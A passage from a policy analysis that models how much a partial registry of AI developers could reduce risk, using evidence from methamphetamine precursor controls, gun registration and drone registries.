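| Foreign developers serving the market | 50–85% | 25–65% | Many want to keep European customers, but some only publish weights and some stay below the threshold |
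| Foreign developers outside the market | No duty | 0–5% | Only a treaty or a voluntary filing would add them |
| State projects | Usually no duty | 0–10% | Exemptions and secrecy, though a contractor may register |
| Groups modifying open-weight models | 20–60%, of very few | Under 5% | Most changes are too small to count, and copies leave few records |

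## Whether a partial registry reduces risk

Registering a company doesn't change how it trains or secures its models, so a registry could list nearly every large laboratory and still leave people no safer. Any benefit has to come from the duties placed on registered developers, or from officials finding unregistered ones more easily. Some of that benefit may disappear if risky work moves outside the registry.

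### A simple model

One formula combines these effects:

Net reduction in risk = we + (1 − w)h − wd

Here w is the share of total risk that comes from registered actors, e is the cut in their risk from duties tied to registration, and h is the cut in unregistered actors' risk from easier detection. Displacement, d, is the share of registered actors' original risk that reappears among unregistered actors. The table uses e = 0.3, h = 0.1 and d = 0.05.

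| Share of risk from registered actors (w) | Gain from duties | Gain from detection | Loss to displacement | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27% | 1% | 4.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 8% | 1% | 13% |

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them for AI. But the example shows that a registry with large gaps can be useful if officials get better at finding holdouts. At w = 0.2, more of the gain comes from detection than from duties.

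A list with no duties attached has an e close to zero and probably causes little displacement, since developers have few duties to escape. If e and displacement are both zero, the net reduction is 1% at w = 0.9 and 8% at w = 0.2. New York's list is close to this case because the RAISE Act's rules on risk frameworks and incident reports apply to large developers whether or not they file. The list therefore contributes to e only if it makes those developers more likely to obey the rules.

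Higher coverage doesn't always help in this model. If e were only 0.1, the net reduction would be 5.5% at w = 0.9 and 9% at w = 0.2, because duties would cut registered actors' risk by only 5% after displacement, while detection would cut holdouts' risk by 10%. In practice, though, h should rise with coverage, since officials have fewer lawful sites to check when most have registered. Displacement can also make the registry increase total risk, which happens at w = 0.9 once d passes about 0.31.

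### Harms that one developer can cause

The formula adds up risks, which suits harms that accumulate, such as fraud. It works less well for a catastrophe that a single developer could cause. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing one in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

If ten developers each pose an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. A registry that halves the risk from nine of them and doesn't affect the tenth lowers the total to 5.4%. But if the tenth developer's risk is 10%, the total starts at 17.8%, and the same registry lowers it only to 14.0%. Halving only the tenth developer's risk would lower the total slightly more, to 13.2%.

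The nine registered developers are still worth regulating, because halving their risk removes 3.8 percentage points from the total in the second case, nearly as much as the 4.2 in the first. But in the second case, even if the nine became perfectly safe, the total could not fall below 10% until officials dealt with the unregistered tenth developer.

### Methamphetamine and its suppliers

Drug precursors provide some of the best evidence on whether controlling known suppliers reduces harm. In mid-1995, American authorities acted against companies that were diverting ephedrine and pseudoephedrine to methamphetamine producers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%. Property and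 violent crime did not fall substantially.

Prices returned to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were near their old levels within 18 months. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the operation still prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions.

Dobkin and Nicosia studied a crackdown on suppliers, not a registry. But at around the same time, a law came into force that required distributors, importers and exporters of ephedrine products to register with the DEA and ended a record-keeping exemption for some of those products. Cunningham and Liu attributed a very similar fall to that law. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reports both sets of results.

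| Measure | Fall that Dobkin and Nicosia attribute to the crackdown | Fall that Cunningham, Liu and colleagues attribute to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions, California | 50% | 48% |
| Treatment admissions, California | 35% | 39% |
| Arrests, California | 50% | 51% |
| Purity | 70 percentage points, California | 68 percentage points, continental US |

The two groups probably measured the same collapse. Both compared trends before and after 1995, and that method can't separate the effect of a new registration law from that of a crackdown in the same year. Cocaine and heroin arrests didn't change much, so a general change in policing is an unlikely explanation. But this evidence doesn't show how much of the fall would have happened if the authorities had registered suppliers without closing the rogue ones.

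Cunningham and Liu also found that methamphetamine admissions in California fell by 35% after a 1989 law made wholesalers keep chemical sales records that investigators could inspect. Admissions fell by 53% after a 1997 law tightened wholesale controls on pseudoephedrine products. A related measure in 1996 had no detectable effect, perhaps because large producers weren't using the products it covered.

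Giommoni and colleagues examined 26 studies of 37 interventions and classed 14 as effective. Those 14 were the two closures of rogue companies, five of the ten rules for wholesalers and seven of the 25 rules for retailers. The retail rules often reduced the number of small laboratories without affecting the drug's price, because large producers don't buy their ingredients from pharmacies.

In June 1995 the DEA considered exempting retailers from registration, but decided that this would leave a significant portion of ephedrine sales unregulated. The concern about coverage was sensible, but Giommoni and colleagues' results suggest that most of the risk was further up the supply chain, where there were fewer companies to watch.

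Nearly all the studies in the review evaluate each law as a whole, so they don't show what registration or record-keeping achieved by itself. Studies of an electronic system for recording sales in Queensland, Australia, are an exception, but their results were inconsistent. The studies in the review also contain little information about how strictly officials enforced each law. They support the claim that controlling a few important suppliers can disrupt a dangerous activity, but they can't provide a value of e for a registry alone.

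### Where the trade went

Soon after the DEA began requiring record-keeping for ephedrine tablets in April 1994, laboratory operators changed their ingredients, according to the DEA's *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized*. In a later notice, the DEA acknowledged that the law requiring registration had led to more diversion of pseudoephedrine tablets, which prompted Congress to pass another law.

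Production also moved abroad. Between 2004 and 2006, many American states restricted sales of medicines containing pseudoephedrine. One study in Giommoni and colleagues' review found that the state laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% but did not change consumption, arrests or price. A later study by Freylejer and Orr suggests this was because Mexican imports replaced much of the lost supply after the restrictions more than doubled the cost of making the drug in the United States. Near the border, the imported share rose from about 60% to between 75% and 85%. Imports cancelled between 62% and 83% of the price rise that the restrictions would otherwise have caused.

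If displacement cancelled the same proportion of a registry's effect on registered AI developers, d would be between 0.19 and 0.25. The net reduction at w = 0.9 would then fall from 23.5% to between about 6% and 11%. Drug prices and AI risks are very different, so this only tests how sensitive the model is to d. But it suggests that d = 0.05 could be far too low for an activity that moves easily.

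Displacement can also change who runs the market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* examined the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated. Arrests and non-fatal poisonings didn't fall after the country tightened its precursor rules, but organised crime and foreign groups became more involved. An AI registry could have a similar effect if it pushed out small developers and left the work to groups better at hiding.

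The effects of some restrictions lasted much longer. In 2006 the United States regulated sodium permanganate, which cocaine producers had been using as a substitute for another controlled chemical. The price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery after several years. Giommoni and colleagues think cocaine and heroin producers have fewer alternative chemicals and can't relocate as easily as methamphetamine producers. They also want more evidence for such a large effect. Most countries get their cocaine from South America, so if the American rule caused the shortage, researchers should find shortages in other countries too.

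Training a frontier model is more like making cocaine than methamphetamine, because it is harder to move. It depends on scarce chips and large buildings, so a company can move a training run to another country only if it has enough computing power there. Modifying an open-weight model is closer to making methamphetamine, since people can do it almost anywhere and have several models to choose from. A registry would therefore probably displace more activity if it imposed heavy duties on people who modify models than if it concentrated on the largest training runs.

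Better records can also make a problem look worse. In 2005, Queensland connected its pharmacies to an electronic system for recording pseudoephedrine sales. One study found that police detected more illegal laboratories once 90% of pharmacies had joined, but another found no significant change in production offences. The increase could mean that the system helped police find laboratories, that producers had opened more small ones, or both. An AI regulator that found more unregistered developers after opening its registry would have the same difficulty interpreting the increase.

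### Gun registration and crime

Research on guns examines registration more directly, but usually alongside licensing. Webster, Vernick and Hepburn, in *Relationship between licensing, registration, and other gun sales laws*, traced guns that police had recovered in 25 American cities. In the five cities whose states required both licensing and registration, in-state dealers had first sold an average of 33.7% of the guns. The figure was 72.7% in the seven cities with only one requirement and 84.2% in the 13 with neither.

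Those differences are large, but they describe where the guns came from, not how many there were. A city might have 1,000 crime guns, 842 from dealers in its own state and 158 from elsewhere. If new laws cut the in-state guns to 80 and left the others unchanged, the in-state share would fall to about 34% and the total would fall by 76%. If traffickers instead replaced every missing in-state gun with one from another state, the in-state share could fall just as far while the total stayed at 1,000.

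There is good reason to expect some replacement. Webster and colleagues found that the laws appeared less effective in cities where many people lived nearby in a state without them. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* found a compatible pattern in data from 2010 to 2017. States with more gun laws supplied crime guns to fewer other states but received them from more states.

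Webster and colleagues also grouped cities that had only registration with cities that had only licensing, so their averages don't show what registration does by itself. Unlike registration, licensing lets officials refuse a buyer. Later research on homicide is more favourable to licensing. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* linked laws requiring a permit for every gun purchase to an 18.3% lower rate of firearm homicide, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.9% to 32.0%). Universal background checks without a permit system made no clear difference.

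The research organisation RAND has reviewed studies of gun policy for a decade. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found the evidence on recording and registering gun sales inconclusive, meaning that the studies can't establish whether registration has an effect. RAND (2026) drew on 207 studies, up from 67 in its first edition, and expressed more confidence that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides.

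Murphy and Morral (2026) explain in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* that this is hard to settle because there are only 50 states to compare, and states often pass several related gun laws within a short time. Researchers then have few places where one law was in force without the others. Counting a state's gun laws avoids that problem, but it treats all the laws as interchangeable. The count may also reflect a state's general willingness to regulate rather than the effect of any particular law.

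The effect of Canada's long-gun registry is just as hard to isolate. According to the RCMP, the 1995 law that created it also introduced a new licensing system, increased penalties for serious gun crimes and prohibited many small handguns. Licensing became compulsory two years before registration, so a fall in deaths around that time could have several causes.

Several studies found no clear fall in deaths linked to Canada's gun laws. *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (Langmann, 2020) compared gun deaths with other deaths from 1981 to 2016 to see whether the two diverged after the laws of 1991, 1994 and 2001. Total suicides among men did not fall. Among men aged 45 to 59, gun suicides fell after the first two laws but hangings rose, leaving the total almost unchanged. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* (Langmann, 2023) applied the same method to killings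 of three or more people between 1974 and 2020. Incidents with and without guns both became about 3% less frequent each year.

Other researchers read the Canadian evidence differently. Greenberg and colleagues stated that all but one of the studies they reviewed had found a fall in homicide. *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”* argues that they left out three good studies and misinterpreted others. Neither side has isolated the effect of the long-gun registry. The registry's abolition in 2012 would be a cleaner test because licensing continued, but Langmann's 2020 study focused on the dates when Canada introduced its laws.

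### Drone incidents

Trends in drone incidents can't show whether registration reduced risk either. The United States introduced its registry nationwide in 2015, so no state was left without one for comparison. The number of reports also depends on how many drones are flying and how readily pilots report incidents. If reports rose by 20% while flights rose by 50%, reports per flight would have fallen by 20%.

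The months in 2017 when hobbyists didn't have to register their drones are a poor test of whether registration reduces risk, because hundreds of thousands of owners had already registered and their drones still carried the numbers. Later data are hard to compare because Remote ID changed what police could observe. A fair test would need to count flights as well as incidents and separate registered drones from unregistered ones.

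### Whether only the careful register

Critics of registries argue that only careful people register and that dangerous people ignore the requirement. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, makes a similar case against the country's recent gun controls. Police officers told its researchers that they worried about guns smuggled from the United States and privately made guns, not about lawful owners. The institute found no evidence that registering long guns reduces gun crime. *Handgun Licensing and Registration 2000* (2000), by the Violence Policy Center, a gun control group, also warned of "serious questions" about what such systems could achieve.

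Privately made guns support this objection because no dealer records a sale. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* found that they became more common among crime guns between 2010 and 2021, especially in San Francisco. But it also found that police were recovering more guns soon after a legal purchase, and that only 6% to 8% of recovered crime guns had previously been reported stolen. Criminals were still getting guns through lawful sales, either by buying them or by getting them from the buyer, so records of those sales included some crime guns.

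The objection is weaker for AI if large, lawful companies create much of the risk. These companies have the most computing power and some of the most capable models, and they can cause accidents despite good intentions. The incidents that the EU began investigating in 2026 involved AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that would appear on almost any registry of developers. But these incidents can't show what share of the risk such companies create, because well-known companies are more likely to disclose incidents than anonymous ones.

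Even if critics are right that unregistered actors account for 80% of the risk, the earlier inputs give a net risk reduction of 13%, or 5% if the registry doesn't help officials find holdouts at all. The critics' case therefore depends on detection as well as on who is dangerous. It is stronger where holdouts leave few records, such as when people run a modified open-weight model on their own computers.

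Registered companies can help officials find unregistered ones. In its account of the 1995 crackdown, the U.S. Department of Justice reports that legitimate chemical companies voluntarily helped stop 11 shipments, totalling 15.5 tonnes, from reaching rogue firms. By comparison, the DEA seized 25 tonnes from three rogue companies between May and December. Investigators also used seized records to show that one manufacturer had bought about 191 tonnes of bulk ingredients. Chip sellers and cloud companies could help an AI regulator in the same way.

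Registration can also help with tracing. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute accepts that gun sales records give police a tool against straw purchasing, which is buying a gun for someone who can't legally buy one. An AI registry could similarly help investigators learn who trained a model used in an attack. If the attacker had modified an open-weight model, the entry might lead investigators only to the original developer, who could still explain how the model worked. Because tracing usually begins after the harm, it does more to prevent a second attack than the first.

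Registration also has to reduce harm by enough to justify the burden on careful developers. If 20 developers each spent $300,000 a year on registration, the total would be $6 million. A bare list that cut risk by 1% would cover that cost if the expected harm from AI exceeded $600 million a year. If it cut risk by 8%, the threshold would be $75 million. Stronger duties would cost developers much more, so they would have to reduce risk by correspondingly more.

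### False reassurance and stolen records

A registry can increase risk if people mistake registration for a safety check. A business might test a model less thoroughly because its developer displays an official logo, even though nobody in government has examined the model. If this reduced e from 0.3 to 0.2, the net reduction at w = 0.9 would fall from 23.5% to 14.5%. Regulators could reduce this danger by stating on every public entry that registration isn't approval and showing whether anyone outside the developer has evaluated the model.

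Officials can make the same mistake about the whole registry. Syria appeared to have given up its sarin after inspectors removed its declared chemical weapons, but its forces used sarin again in 2017. An AI regulator might announce that every known developer had registered, then cut the budget for finding unknown ones. That would reduce h when most of the remaining risk came from holdouts. Reporting the estimated number of missing developers alongside the number registered would make the cut harder to defend.

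A registry could also increase risk if its contents were stolen. Intruders have already broken into the American system that held chemical plants' security plans, and an AI registry could hold equally useful information. If there were a 2% chance each year of a theft that raised total risk by 10%, the expected increase in risk would be 0.2%. That is small compared with a 23.5% reduction, but it would cancel a fifth of the benefit of a bare list that reduced risk by only 1%.

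A bare list would give thieves much less to steal, but the most sensitive details are also among the most useful to a regulator. Officials could inspect those details on the developer's premises and record only their conclusions. They would be unable to search the full results later, but a single break-in would no longer expose every developer's weaknesses.
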